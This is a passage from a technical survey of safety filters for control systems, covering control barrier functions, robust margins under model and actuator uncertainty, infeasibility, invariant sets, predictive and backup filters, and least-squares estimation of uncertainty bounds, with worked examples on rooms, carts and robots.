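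Goel's test catches both failures. It checks that the corrected input satisfies every constraint and that no violated constraint has a negative multiplier. The multiplier describes how strongly a constraint pushes the input, and a negative one means the input would move closer to the proposal if the filter stopped holding that constraint at equality. If the test fails, the filter can try every small combination of constraints until one passes. There are at most 56 combinations with two inputs and ten constraints, but 1,351 with three inputs and 20 constraints.

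General-purpose solvers avoid this search, but some engineers would rather not run one inside a control loop. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* that an aircraft maker would have to certify the solver for every flight scenario. In reinforcement learning, where thousands of simulations may run in parallel, solving an optimization problem for every action takes too much computation. Their method divides the states into regions, each with its own formula for the filtered input. The number of regions grows combinatorially with the number of constraints. To avoid searching through them at every step, the filter checks whether the state is still in the same region and calls a solver only when it has left.

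Clipping can be exact again when several constraints depend on the same combination of inputs. The upper and lower limits on room 1, for example, both depend on 0.5u₁ + 0.1u₂, so the filter can treat this combination as a single number and find the interval it must lie in. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) groups constraints in this way and shows that, with suitable weights on the size of a change to the input, clipping each combination separately gives the exact projection. For the two rooms, clipping is exact if a change is measured by its effect on the two temperatures instead of in kilowatts.

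### Control barrier functions

A model with one-hour steps suits a building, but a car or a walking robot can get into trouble between steps. In continuous time, the model gives the rate of change of the state:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x) u.

The drift, f, describes how the system moves without any input, and g describes how the input acts. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the 23 °C limit in a single room, h can be 2 − x.

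In the 1940s, the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that, under mild conditions, the state stays in the set exactly when h is never falling at the edge. A filter that used only this rule would do nothing until the state reached the edge and then intervene abruptly. A control barrier function extends the rule to the whole set. As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define it, h is a control barrier function if at every state some permitted input satisfies

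ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the state is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach.

The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with γ > 0. If the condition holds at all times, h(t)e^{γt} never falls, because its rate of change, e^{γt}(ḣ + γh), is nonnegative. So h(t) is at least h(0)e^{−γt}, which stays positive if h starts positive. If a disturbance pushes the state outside the set, h becomes negative and the condition makes it rise, which moves the state back toward the set.

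For the room, suppose a tenth of the deviation disappears per hour and each kilowatt adds half a degree per hour, so that ẋ = −0.1x + 0.5u. The condition becomes

u ≤ (0.1x + γ(2 − x))/0.5.

At 23 °C the limit is 0.4 kilowatts for any γ, just enough to replace the heat the room loses. At 22 °C it is 1.2 kilowatts if γ is 0.5 and 4.2 kilowatts if γ is 2. With a larger γ, the filter intervenes later and the room can approach 23 °C faster. But the guarantee assumes the filter updates continuously. If the equipment held 4.2 kilowatts for an hour, starting at 22 °C, the room would reach 23.9 °C.

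Because u enters ẋ linearly, the condition defines a half-space of inputs at each state, even if f, g and h are complicated functions of the state. The filter therefore solves the same kind of quadratic program as before. It minimises ‖u − u_nom‖², where u_nom is the proposal, subject to

∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x) u ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here ∇h is the gradient of h. With one such constraint and no input limits, the earlier half-space formula gives the solution. Each further barrier function adds another half-space constraint.

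In principle, the form of this condition is not restrictive. Ames and colleagues report that h meets the definition for some α if the safe set is closed and bounded, its edge is regular, and at least one controller can keep the system inside. In practice, the designer has to pick one α, and a cautious choice blocks inputs that would have been safe. Finding a suitable h can also be hard.

The filter makes the smallest possible change, so the corrected input lies on the edge of the half-space, with no margin for error. In *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters*, Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026) multiply the filter's correction by a factor κ for a linear system with one linear constraint. The system stays safe if κ is at least 1, but if κ is below 1, for example because an actuator delivers only 95% of the correction, the barrier condition fails at every state where the filter intervenes.

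### Inputs that act through a second derivative

A driver controls a car's acceleration, but the safety constraint usually concerns its position. Let h be the distance to a wall, v the speed toward it and u the acceleration toward it. Then ḣ = −v, which does not contain u. The barrier condition becomes v ≤ γh, so no choice of u can change whether it holds at this instant.

The standard solution is to treat that condition as a new barrier function. Let ψ = ḣ + γ₁h, and require ψ̇ ≥ −γ₂ψ. For the car this gives

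u ≤ γ₁γ₂h − (γ₁ + γ₂)v,

which is a limit on the input. If ψ never becomes negative, the first condition always holds, and so h stays positive too. If the input appears only in a third or later derivative, the designer repeats the step. The result is a high-order control barrier function, or an exponential one in the version with constant gains that Ames and colleagues describe.

The guarantee covers only starting states where both h and ψ are non-negative. The car in the first section, two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, has a positive h. But its ψ is negative unless γ₁ exceeds 73 per second, and a filter with a gain that large would need impossibly strong brakes.

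With ordinary gains, the method can be quite conservative. If the car is 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and both gains are 0.5 per second, the filter makes it brake at 7.5 m/s² or more, although steady braking at 4 m/s² would stop it just in time. Raising both gains to 1 per second removes this restriction, but the filter then also accepts a speed of 45 m/s at the same distance, where it requires braking of at least 40 m/s², about four times gravitational acceleration. If the brakes can't supply that, no input is admissible.

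Ames and colleagues describe a two-legged robot that has to walk across stepping stones. The foot must land on a stone, which constrains its position only at the end of each step. The designers turned this into constraints for the whole step by drawing two circles and keeping the foot inside the larger and outside the smaller, so that it comes down on the stone. Since the motors act on the foot's acceleration, both constraints need the second-order version. In simulation, the robot crossed stones with varying gaps.

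### Uncertain drift

The barrier condition depends on f and g, so errors in either can make it wrong. Errors in the drift f are easier to handle. If the unknown part of the drift has length at most ē, it can lower ḣ by at most ē‖∇h‖, so the filter adds this margin to the constraint. For example, if sunshine can warm the single room by up to 0.2 degrees per hour, the limit on heating falls by 0.4 kilowatts at every temperature, and the filter allows no heating at 23 °C.

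The unknown part may also lie in a set with another shape. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that a linear program gives the worst case over a polytope, a region with flat sides, and that there is usually a formula for an interval. The filter can compute the worst case before it chooses the input, so the main problem remains a quadratic program whatever the shape of the set, as long as the actuator limits are linear.

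This margin is exact in that every input it excludes would violate the barrier condition for some drift in the set. At the edge of the safe set, such a violation means the system could leave the safe set. Further inside, the excluded input might have been harmless, because the barrier condition is stricter there than safety requires.

With a high-order barrier, if a gust of wind can change a vehicle's position directly, then ḣ is uncertain, and so is ψ. The designer then has to include a margin in ψ as well as in the final constraint on the input.

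### Uncertain actuation

When g is uncertain, the possible error grows with the input, as it did with an uncertain B. Long and colleagues bound the norm of the combined error in f and g by e, so the margin is e‖∇h‖‖(1, u)‖, where the 1 accounts for the drift. The constraint is again a second-order cone.

For a known h, this margin is exact for the norm bound. Long and colleagues also let h and its gradient be uncertain, as they are when a robot estimates an obstacle's shape from laser scans. Finding the exact worst case is then a non-convex problem, so they bound each error term separately and add the bounds. The result is safe but conservative, because the terms may not all be able to reach their worst values at once.

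They tested the method on a simulated robot following paths through ten environments, with ten runs in each. A filter that ignored errors in its estimates succeeded in 82% of runs at the lowest level of sensor noise and 37% at the highest. The robust filter succeeded in every run at all three noise levels, but it strayed further from the intended path. In one environment where both filters always succeeded, a measure of the gap between the actual and intended paths was 0.572 with the robust filter and 0.395 with the other. The experiment varied the noise in the laser scans and not the error in the robot's dynamics, so it mainly shows the value of allowing for an uncertain h. The error bounds were 99.99% confidence limits from neural networks, so they are only as reliable as the networks' estimates of their own uncertainty.

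**Sector bounds.** Sometimes the engineer trusts the model but not the actuator. Buch, Liao and Seiler (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties*, assume that the actuator's output lies between two multiples of the command, for example between 50% and 150% of it. On a graph of output against command, these bounds are two straight lines, and the region between them is the sector. The actuator's response to a given command may change over time, as long as it stays in the sector.

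If the sector is symmetric around the command and the error is at most a fraction σ of the command, the margin is σ‖u‖‖∇h·g‖. Unlike the margin for a general model error, this margin is zero when the command is zero. With one input, it gives the same two-case rule as the scalar filter in discrete time. At 22 °C with γ = 0.5, the heating limit falls from 1.2 kilowatts to 0.8, because the equipment might deliver 50% more heat than the filter commands. If the room needed at least one kilowatt of cooling, the filter would have to command two, because the equipment might deliver only half.

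With several inputs, the margin again produces a cone. The margin is exact if an error can mix the inputs, so that a command to one actuator also disturbs another. It is too large if each actuator has only its own error. In that case, Buch and colleagues use a separate sector for each actuator, with a margin that sums terms of the form σ|uᵢ|. Splitting each input into a positive and a negative part lets the filter handle the absolute values with linear constraints and solve a quadratic program.

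In one simulation, a car travelled at 28 metres per second toward an obstacle with a radius of three metres. The steering could be wrong by up to half the command, and the simulation used the worst error at every moment. Without a filter, the car hit the obstacle. With an ordinary barrier filter, it cut slightly into the forbidden circle, and with the robust filter it stayed out. When the steering worked perfectly, filters designed for larger errors still made the car take a wider path around the obstacle.

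**Duality.** A filter can avoid cones if the uncertainty lies in a list of parameters with known ranges. The previous section mentioned the method of Cohen and colleagues as an alternative to checking every corner of a box. They assume that the parameters enter the model linearly and that each unknown actuator strength multiplies its own input.

For a fixed input, a linear program finds the worst parameters by minimising their contribution to ḣ. This program is awkward to place inside another optimisation because the constraint must hold at the minimum. Its dual is a maximisation, and any feasible dual variables give a lower bound on the worst case, so the filter only needs to find one set of them whose bound satisfies the constraint. It can search for the input and the dual variables together in a single quadratic program. Because the best lower bound equals the worst case, the filter still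 allows every input that satisfies the robust condition.

The method is therefore exact for the box, but the box may include combinations of parameters that cannot occur. For example, suppose a cart at its speed limit has a mass m between 1 and 2 kilograms, and a known force of 10 newtons pushes it forward. The filter must brake with 10 newtons to stop the cart speeding up, whatever its mass. But if the designer treats the drift, 10/m, and the strength of the input, 1/m, as separate unknowns, the worst case combines the drift of the light cart with the weak response of the heavy one, and the filter brakes with 20 newtons.

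*A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (2026) studies this problem for systems whose state is uncertain. In one of its examples, treating the constraint's two coefficients separately leaves no feasible input. The paper uses duality to keep them linked. For the cart, the designer can get the same benefit by making 1/m a single parameter that multiplies the total force.

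Other papers combine these constraints with bounds that change while the system runs. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) uses duality and error bounds from an estimator. In *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026), the cone constraint loosens as the system tracks its reference model more closely.

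**Errors with memory.** A sector bound relates the actuator's current output to its current command, so it can't describe a delay or a slow response. *Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2021) handles such errors by limiting their total energy over time rather than their size at each moment. The filter must simulate a small auxiliary system alongside the real one to track how much error is still possible. Buch and colleagues say this covers more kinds of error than their own method but tends to produce even more conservative paths.

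## When no input is admissible

The filter can clip an action only if at least one input is safe for every parameter in the uncertainty set. In the room example, the interval of such inputs is never empty while the temperature is within the band. With a larger uncertainty set, a weaker heater or a second constraint, it may be empty.

### When the interval disappears

Suppose the expected next state must stay between −D and D. An input is admissible if the largest and smallest expected next states over the box both lie within these limits. The two requirements combine into one:

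|â x + b̂ u| + ε|x| + ε|u| ≤ D.

The first term is how far from zero the estimated system would be after the step, and the other two are the most that errors in a and b can add. The input u = −â x/b̂ would bring the estimated system to exactly zero. Moving u toward this value by one unit lowers the first term by b̂ and raises the last by at most ε. Since b̂ is larger than ε, the left-hand side is smallest at this input, so if it isn't admissible, no input is. For positive â, substituting it into the inequality gives the condition for a non-empty interval:

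|x| ≤ b̂D/(ε(â + b̂)).

A distant state requires a large input, and the possible errors grow with both until they no longer fit between the limits. If the parameters were known exactly, ε would be zero and a strong enough actuator could bring the system back from any state.

The condition also shows whether the system can ever reach a state with no admissible input. An admissible input keeps the expected next state within D, so with noise of at most w̄ the actual next state is within D + w̄. If D + w̄ is no larger than the limit on |x|, every state the system can reach has an admissible input. The table gives the numbers for â = b̂ = D = 1.

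| ε | Largest \|x\| with an admissible input | Largest noise the filter tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

At ε = 0.5, any noise, however small, can push the system to a state with no admissible input. For the room, where D is 1.5, an admissible input exists up to 5.4 degrees from the target, and the noise can move the temperature at most 2 degrees from it. The errors in a and b could rise from 0.1 to 0.27 before the filter might fail inside the band.

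Schiffer and Janson give a similar condition for bounded noise. A simple linear controller can keep the system safe at the start of learning if the initial uncertainty set is small enough, and the allowed size shrinks as the noise bound grows.

With unbounded noise, the system can always reach a state with no admissible input, but the probability depends heavily on ε. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of moving from a state with an admissible input to one without is at most about 3 in 100,000 when ε is 0.1, but can be as high as one in four when ε is 0.3.

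### What the code does when the limits cross

When the lower limit u_L exceeds the upper limit u_U, max(min(u, u_U), u_L) returns u_L and min(u_U, max(u_L, u)) returns u_U. Neither formula produces an error, and the result looks like any other input.

If an unusually large disturbance pushes the state of the system with ε = 0.1 to 6, the lower limit on the input is −5.82 and the upper limit is −6.22, so no input is admissible. The first formula returns −5.82 whatever the nominal controller proposes. If the true system is a = 1.1 and b = 0.9, the expected next state is then 1.36, above the limit of 1. The second formula returns −6.22, and if the true system is a = 0.9 and b = 1.1, the expected next state is −1.44, below the limit of −1. Each formula protects one state limit at the expense of the other, and which one it protects depends only on the order of max and min.

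A program that compares the limits first can choose a better input. The input −6, which would bring the estimated system to zero, keeps the expected next state within 1.2 of zero for every pair in the box, and no other input has a smaller worst case. This input still breaks the constraint, so the program should also report the failure.

Schiffer and Janson's algorithm has no such check, but their guarantees are for long runs, where it matters less. After the warm-up, the error in their estimates is at most of order T^(−1/4) for a run of T steps, so the range of states with an admissible input grows roughly as T^(1/4). The largest disturbance in the run grows much more slowly for the kinds of noise they allow. In a short run, the limits could still cross, leaving no admissible input.

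### When the equipment is too weak

So far the input has had no limit. Suppose now that the room's equipment can supply or remove at most one kilowatt. At 22 °C the filter allows any input from −1 to 0.83 kilowatts. But the uncertainty set includes a = 1.0 and b = 0.4, for which the room keeps all of its excess heat and full cooling lowers the temperature by only 0.4 degrees per hour. If the sun adds half a degree every hour, the room warms by 0.1 degrees per hour even at full cooling, so no available input is admissible above 22.9 °C.

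A wider band would only delay this. The equipment needs at least 1.25 kilowatts to guarantee a band of any width, enough to remove half a degree per hour when b is 0.4. A wide interval at the current state therefore doesn't ensure an admissible input later. Control engineers distinguish pointwise feasibility, where a safe input exists now, from recursive feasibility, where choosing a safe input now guarantees that another will exist at the next step.

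### Measuring how much room is left

Fikri's filter for a two-wheeled balancing robot computes how close it is to having no admissible input. The robot has one input, the torque on its wheels, and four limits. It must stay within 8 centimetres of its starting point in either direction and tilt by no more than 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) either way. The tilt and position limits conflict because the wheels must drive forward to catch a body that is tipping forward, which brings the robot closer to its position limit.

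Each limit becomes a second-order barrier condition, which sets either a lower or an upper bound on the torque. The filter takes the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound, including the motor's own limits, as the ends of the admissible interval. Fikri calls the upper end minus the lower end the feasibility reserve. The filter has a range of torques to choose from if the reserve is positive, exactly one if it is zero, and none if it is negative.

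The filter must also allow for an unknown push on the robot. Guarding against the largest possible push at all times would be very restrictive, so a disturbance observer estimates the current push by comparing the robot's motion with the motion the model predicts from the applied torque. The observer also computes a guaranteed bound on its error. This bound starts from a known limit on the initial error and settles at a value that depends on how fast the push can change, how fast the observer responds, and how wrong the model may be. The filter then guards against every push within that bound of the estimate, and against every model error within a separate bound.

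In the hardest test, the push rises to 12 newtons in two stages and then stops. With the robot upright and at rest, the observer's error radius settles at 0.54 newtons. A filter that instead guards against any push of up to 12 newtons has no admissible torque even at the start, because its lower torque limit is 1.5 newton-metres above its upper limit.

Fikri ran this test with a torque limit of 1.18 newton-metres on 16 versions of the robot. In each version, four coefficients of the linear model were off by 0.35%, in a different combination of directions. The robot broke a safety limit in all 16 cases without the filter and in none with it, but the smallest reserve with the filter was only 0.00727 newton-metres, about 0.6% of the torque limit. This occurred after 1.286 seconds, when the tilt constraint required at least 1.173 of the available 1.18 newton-metres. The nominal controller had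 proposed 0.767. If the filter had been given the actual push and model error, the reserve at that moment would have been 0.054 newton-metres, so guarding against uncertainty used most of the reserve.

Three other published methods, adapted to this robot, failed in all 16 cases. Fikri cautions that these results apply to the adaptations and uncertainty bounds tested and are not a general comparison of the methods.

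The small reserve mattered when the simulation used the robot's full nonlinear equations instead of the linear model. With the same settings, the filter completed all 16 runs of a milder test but only 8 of the 16 runs of the hard one. In the other eight, it ran out of admissible torques 1.8 to 2.6 seconds into the run. All eight had the same error in the coefficient that describes how a tilt makes the robot tip faster. The bound on model error did not cover the nonlinear terms, so these failures don't contradict the theory, but they show that a little extra error can use up such a reserve.

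The reserve can also help an engineer choose a motor. For a given region of states, estimates and error radii, the engineer compares the largest lower bound on torque with the smallest upper bound, counting the motor's limits among the bounds. If the largest lower bound is no greater than the smallest upper bound, the filter has an admissible torque throughout the region. But this doesn't show that the robot stays in the region. Fikri states that pointwise feasibility does not by itself establish recursive feasibility and leaves the latter as an open problem.

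### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

In the scalar system, the state is a single number, so a limit on the next state restricts all of it. With more than one state variable, a limit on some variables can leave others unrestricted, as in the earlier example of the speeding car two feet from a wall.

Take a cart with position p and speed v that moves in steps of one second:

p' = p + v, v' = v + u.

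A cart must not go past 10 metres, and its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 1 m/s per step. If it is at 5 metres and moving at 3 m/s, it will be at 8 metres after the next step whatever the input, so a one-step check passes every input. But even full braking from 5 metres takes the cart to 8, 10 and then 11 metres, which is past the limit. From 4 metres at the same speed, full braking takes it to 7 and 9 metres and stops it at 10. The filter therefore has to restrict combinations of position and speed.

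### Robust control invariant sets

A control invariant set is robust if each of its states has a single input that keeps the system in the set for every disturbance and parameter value under consideration. The same input has to work for all of them because the filter must choose it without access to their actual values. A filter that keeps the system in such a set always has an admissible input.

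For the cart moving at 3 m/s with perfect brakes, the set extends to 4 metres, 6 metres short of the limit. If the brakes might deliver only half the braking the filter commands, the cart may need 10.5 metres to stop, so it must start braking much earlier.

The standard way to find the largest such set starts with the set of all states that satisfy the constraints. Each pass removes the states from which no input is guaranteed to keep the system in the current set, and the next pass repeats the check on the smaller set. For the scalar system with a strong enough actuator, the first pass removes nothing when D + w̄ is within the limit derived above. For the room with one-kilowatt equipment, each pass removes a tenth of a degree from both ends of the band until nothing is left.

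This calculation quickly becomes impractical with more state variables. In *Scalable Robust Safety Filter with Unknown Disturbance Set*, Gruber and Althoff stopped an existing method after 24 hours on a six-state model of a four-rotor drone. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* also reports a 24-hour timeout, for a chain of five pendulums with ten state variables. An approximation with zonotopes, symmetric shapes that a computer can add and transform quickly, took about one second. It gives a smaller set than the exact method would, so the filter intervenes earlier than necessary.

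### Predictive safety filters

At each step, a predictive safety filter searches for a plan that begins with the proposed input, satisfies all the constraints, and ends in the terminal set, a small set already known to be safe. If it finds one, it passes the input through unchanged. Otherwise it changes the input as little as possible so that such a plan exists. This avoids computing a large invariant set in advance.

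For the cart, the terminal set can be all states in which it is standing still at or before 10 metres. Suppose the cart is at 3 metres, moving at 3 m/s, and the controller proposes to hold that speed. The cart would then be at 6 metres, still moving at 3 m/s, which is too fast to stop in time. The highest speed at 6 metres from which it could stop in time is 2.33 m/s, so the filter changes the input from 0 to −0.67.

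If the terminal set is control invariant, finding one plan guarantees that another will exist at the next step. The filter can drop the old plan's first action and add one at the end that keeps the system in the terminal set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the terminal set can be small and simple because planning enlarges the region in which the filter can certify safety. For example, a longer plan can certify a speed above 3 m/s for the cart, but a three-step plan can't, however far the cart is from the limit, because the brakes need more time.

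When the model is uncertain, the real system drifts from the plan, and the possible drift grows with each step, so the filter must tighten the constraints more for later steps. If the tightening is too crude, the shifted plan may violate the tightened constraints even though following it would be safe. The filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) deals with this by storing the last plan that met them. If it can't find a new plan, it follows the stored one toward the terminal set. Its guarantee is probabilistic because the real path stays within the allowance for drift with a chosen probability.

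*Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) plans a feedback rule instead of a fixed sequence of inputs. The rule reacts to disturbances as they occur. For every disturbance within the bound, it returns the system to the safe set within a fixed number of steps, and the filter can then start again from there. The same calculation also gives an explicit robust control invariant set.

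### Backup controllers

Another option is to choose the emergency manoeuvre in advance and only simulate it online, as the F-16's collision avoidance system does. Gurriet's *Applied Safety Critical Control* (2020) presents this as a middle way between invariant sets, which scale badly, and predictive control, which needs heavy computation at each step. Gurriet shows that any backup controller that stabilises the system is enough, and illustrates the approach on systems including a Segway, an industrial robot arm, a quadrotor and a lower-body exoskeleton.

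With a backup control barrier function, the designer chooses a backup set in which a backup controller can keep the system indefinitely. A state counts as safe if the backup controller would take the system from there to the backup set within a fixed time without breaking a constraint. The filter then limits how quickly the system may approach the edge of this larger set of safe states. If the model is exact, an admissible input always exists, because the backup controller's input is one.

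When the parameters are uncertain, the simulated path may be wrong. Daş and colleagues therefore estimate the parameters while the system runs and keep a guaranteed bound on the error in each. The filter simulates the backup manoeuvre with the current estimates, bounds how far the real path could be from the simulated one, and tightens the constraints along the path accordingly. As the estimates improve, the tightening shrinks and the filter allows more inputs. The bound on the path error can become very conservative when the simulation is long, but a short simulation covers fewer starting states because the backup controller has less time to reach the backup set.

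Daş and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can still find no admissible input, because the set of states that pass the tightened test may no longer be control invariant. The filter can then switch to the backup controller. The system may leave the tightened set, but it remains within the original set of safe states. This works only if the backup controller can keep the system in the backup set for every parameter value in the initial range.

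A simulation tested the method on a quadrotor carrying out a task near a wall. The backup manoeuvre was full thrust with a tilt away from the wall. The quadrotor was about 59% heavier than its model. An ordinary backup filter that treated the model as exact intervened too late, and the quadrotor flew too low. The robust version kept it within its limits.

Gruber and Althoff also rely on a backup controller, because their method finds a large safe set that usually isn't invariant. From any state in this set, a precomputed controller can steer the system safely into a smaller set and keep it safe from then on, though the system may leave the large set on the way. Their filter keeps the system in the large set when possible and otherwise uses the backup controller. The filter checks the next input while the current one is still acting, and if the solver doesn't finish in time, the backup controller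 also takes over for the next step.

### Softening the constraints

All of these methods assume that the system starts in a safe state and that the model's error bounds hold. If a disturbance larger than those bounds allow pushes the system outside the safe set, a filter with hard constraints may have no solution. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) add a second planning problem that penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution. They tighten the constraints slightly along the plan and add a barrier function at its end, and show that the system then returns over time to the states where the original filter works.

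Softening the filter is useful only if the system can survive the violation. A softened filter would let the cart that starts at 5 metres overshoot to 11 metres and then reverse. That may be acceptable if the limit is a line on the floor, but the cart would crash if the limit were a wall.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* builds recovery into the safe set. The designer computes a robust control invariant set for an artificial disturbance and uses a slightly smaller copy as the safe set in normal operation. If the system is outside the smaller set but inside the larger one, the filter can bring it back using the control effort reserved for the disturbance. In a simulation of the pendulum chain, the smaller set was 90% of the size of the larger one, and the system returned from outside the smaller set even though the nominal controller proposed random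 inputs. Shrinking the smaller set further leaves more room for recovery, but the filter then intervenes more in normal operation.

When no input satisfies the barrier condition, some filters relax that condition rather than the safety limit, which lets the system approach the limit faster. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues warn in *Optimized Control Invariance Conditions for Uncertain Input-Constrained Nonlinear Control Systems* that this can restore pointwise feasibility and still let the system violate the limit.

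For example, suppose a crowd warms the continuous-time room by one degree per hour and the equipment can remove at most one kilowatt. At 22 °C, with full cooling, the temperature still rises by 0.4 degrees per hour, which the barrier condition allows if γ is at least 0.4. At 22.9 °C, γ has to be at least 3.1. By raising γ, the filter can find an admissible input almost up to the limit of 23 °C. At the limit, the condition allows no increase for any γ, but the room is still warming by 0.3 degrees per hour.

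Brunke and colleagues check in advance that at every point on the edge of the safe set, some available input can stop the system from leaving. They then choose how fast the system may approach the edge. Their numerical method for making that choice requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of states and inputs.

### Guarantees and computing costs

The table compares the approaches for a system that starts in a safe state and stays within its error bounds. The last row also covers a system that has already left its safe set.

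| Approach | Prepared in advance | Computed at each step | If the filter finds no safe input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust invariant set | The whole safe set | One safe input | Cannot happen |
| Predictive filter | A small terminal set | A complete plan | Follow the last plan that passed |
| Backup barrier function | A backup controller and a backup set | A simulation and one safe input | Switch to the backup controller |
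| Softened predictive filter | A terminal barrier function | A plan with penalties for violations | Accept a violation and return to safety |

For a scalar system, the online computation time is negligible. On one processor core, Fikri's clipping formula took 11 microseconds per update, compared with 267 for a general solver on the same problem.

With an invariant set, most of the computation happens before the system runs. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, the filter for the ten-state pendulum chain took 3.4 milliseconds per step on average. For an electric motor with two state variables, the designers computed a formula in advance for each of 127 regions of states and proposed actions. The filter then took at most 28 microseconds, well within the motor's 150-microsecond control cycle.

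Planning requires more online computation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* notes that a predictive filter solves a quadratic program if the system and its constraints are linear, but a non-convex problem if the dynamics are nonlinear. Non-convex problems are harder to solve reliably in a fixed time. In the study that also tested the motor, an 80-step planning problem for a linear car model with six state variables took about 6 milliseconds per step. That was fast enough for the car, which updated every 50 milliseconds, but would be far too slow for the motor.

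A backup filter does not search for a plan, but uncertainty makes its optimisation problem larger. The filter of Daş and colleagues has two inputs and six uncertain parameters, and it adds 12 variables for each point at which it checks the simulated path. With 21 such points and the final check on the backup set, the problem has 266 variables.

If the error bounds change while the system is running, the filter may also have to recompute its safe set. Gruber and Althoff needed 19 seconds to compute the first safe set for the six-state quadrotor and 40 minutes for a model with twelve states. Later updates only rescaled the original shapes and took 0.145 seconds and about one second, respectively. Until an update finishes, their filter uses the old backup controller without the formal guarantee.

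## Where the uncertainty bound comes from

The filters in the previous sections take the uncertainty set as given. In the room example, the installer supplied it, with a between 0.8 and 1.0 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. Such ranges can come from physics, datasheets or tests on similar equipment. Data from the running system can then narrow them.

### What the designer has to know beforehand

Data can't supply the first bound, because a learner that knows nothing about a and b can't be sure that any input is safe. Besides a prior box, Schiffer and Janson assume a starting controller that keeps the true system within its limits with a small margin. In principle this controller can replace the box. The learner runs it with small random changes to its inputs for the first log¹⁰(T) of T steps, and then has an estimate good enough to build a box. This only works for extremely long runs, since log¹⁰(T)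 is larger than T until T reaches about 3 × 10¹⁵. Schiffer and Janson write that, to their knowledge, nobody has worked out exactly how much prior information safe learning needs.

Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, make weaker assumptions. Their filter needs upper limits on the noise, on the overall size of the model's matrices, and on how far the states and inputs can range. But a limit on size alone doesn't rule out b = 0, so the filter may find no admissible input at the start, in which case their guarantee doesn't apply.

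### Least squares with a confidence radius

Each hour in the room gives one reading: the deviation x, the input u, and the deviation x' an hour later. Least squares picks the pair (a, b) with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors, (x' − a x − b u)². Regularised least squares adds λ(a² + b²) to this sum, where λ is a small positive number, so that there is a unique answer even with very few readings. The estimate is

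(â, b̂)ᵀ = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀX.

Each row of Z holds the x and u of one reading, X lists the resulting values of x', and I is the identity matrix.

The uncertainty depends on the matrix V = ZᵀZ + λI. Its entries are V₁₁ = λ + Σx², V₂₂ = λ + Σu² and V₁₂ = Σxu. Schiffer and Janson's radius is

ε = B √(max(V₁₁, V₂₂) / (V₁₁V₂₂ − V₁₂²)).

With λ = 1, the factor B is α√(log(V₁₁V₂₂ − V₁₂²) + 4 log T) + ā² + b̄². Here α describes the size of the noise (its standard deviation if the noise is normal), and ā and b̄ are the largest values in the prior box.

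The radius comes from an ellipse. A theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári shows that, with high probability, the errors Δa and Δb satisfy

V₁₁Δa² + 2V₁₂ΔaΔb + V₂₂Δb² ≤ B².

For a given Δa, the left side is smallest when Δb = −V₁₂Δa/V₂₂. Substituting this gives Δa² ≤ B²V₂₂/(V₁₁V₂₂ − V₁₂²). The limit on Δb² is the same with V₁₁ in place of V₂₂ in the numerator, and ε is the larger of the two limits. The theorem holds simultaneously at all times in the run, even if the controller chose its inputs in response to earlier readings.

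Now compare two sets of four readings:

- in the first, the controller always uses u = −2x, so the pairs (x, u) are (0.5, −1), (−0.5, 1), (0.5, −1) and (−0.5, 1);
- in the second, it heats and cools equally often at each temperature, so the pairs are (0.5, −1), (0.5, 1), (−0.5, −1) and (−0.5, 1).

Both sets have V₁₁ = 2 and V₂₂ = 5, but V₁₂ is −2 in the first and 0 in the second, so V₁₁V₂₂ − V₁₂² is 6 in the first and 10 in the second. The table shows the radius if the same readings repeat, for a noise standard deviation of 0.25 degrees and a run of 10,000 hours.

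| Readings | Radius if u = −2x | Radius if u varies independently |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.66 | 2.07 |
| 400 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| 4,000 | 2.72 | 0.10 |

When the input is always proportional to the deviation, as in u = −2x, the radius never shrinks. The next deviation is then (a − 2b)x plus noise, so the readings can only be used to estimate a − 2b. The (a, b) pairs (0.8, 0.45) and (1.0, 0.55) both predict −0.1x, so no amount of this data can distinguish them. In the formula, the part of V₁₁V₂₂ − V₁₂² that doesn't depend on λ is the sum of (uᵢxⱼ − uⱼxᵢ)² over all pairs of readings i and j, and every term is zero when u is proportional to x.

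An ordinary linear controller sets the input in proportion to the state, so their effects can't be separated from its data. Schiffer and Janson's learner therefore adds random perturbations to the input during its warm-up. Clipping also breaks the proportion, which affects learning in ways the next section covers.

Even with varied inputs, it takes 4,000 hours, or five and a half months, to match the installer's original error bound of 0.1. It takes this long partly because the estimated bound allows only a very small risk of failure, about 1/T², or one in 100 million here. But accepting a 1% risk would only reduce the radius after 400 readings from 0.31 to 0.25. Until the estimated bound is as tight as the installer's, the filter can use the overlap of the prior box and the estimated one, since the true pair lies in both.

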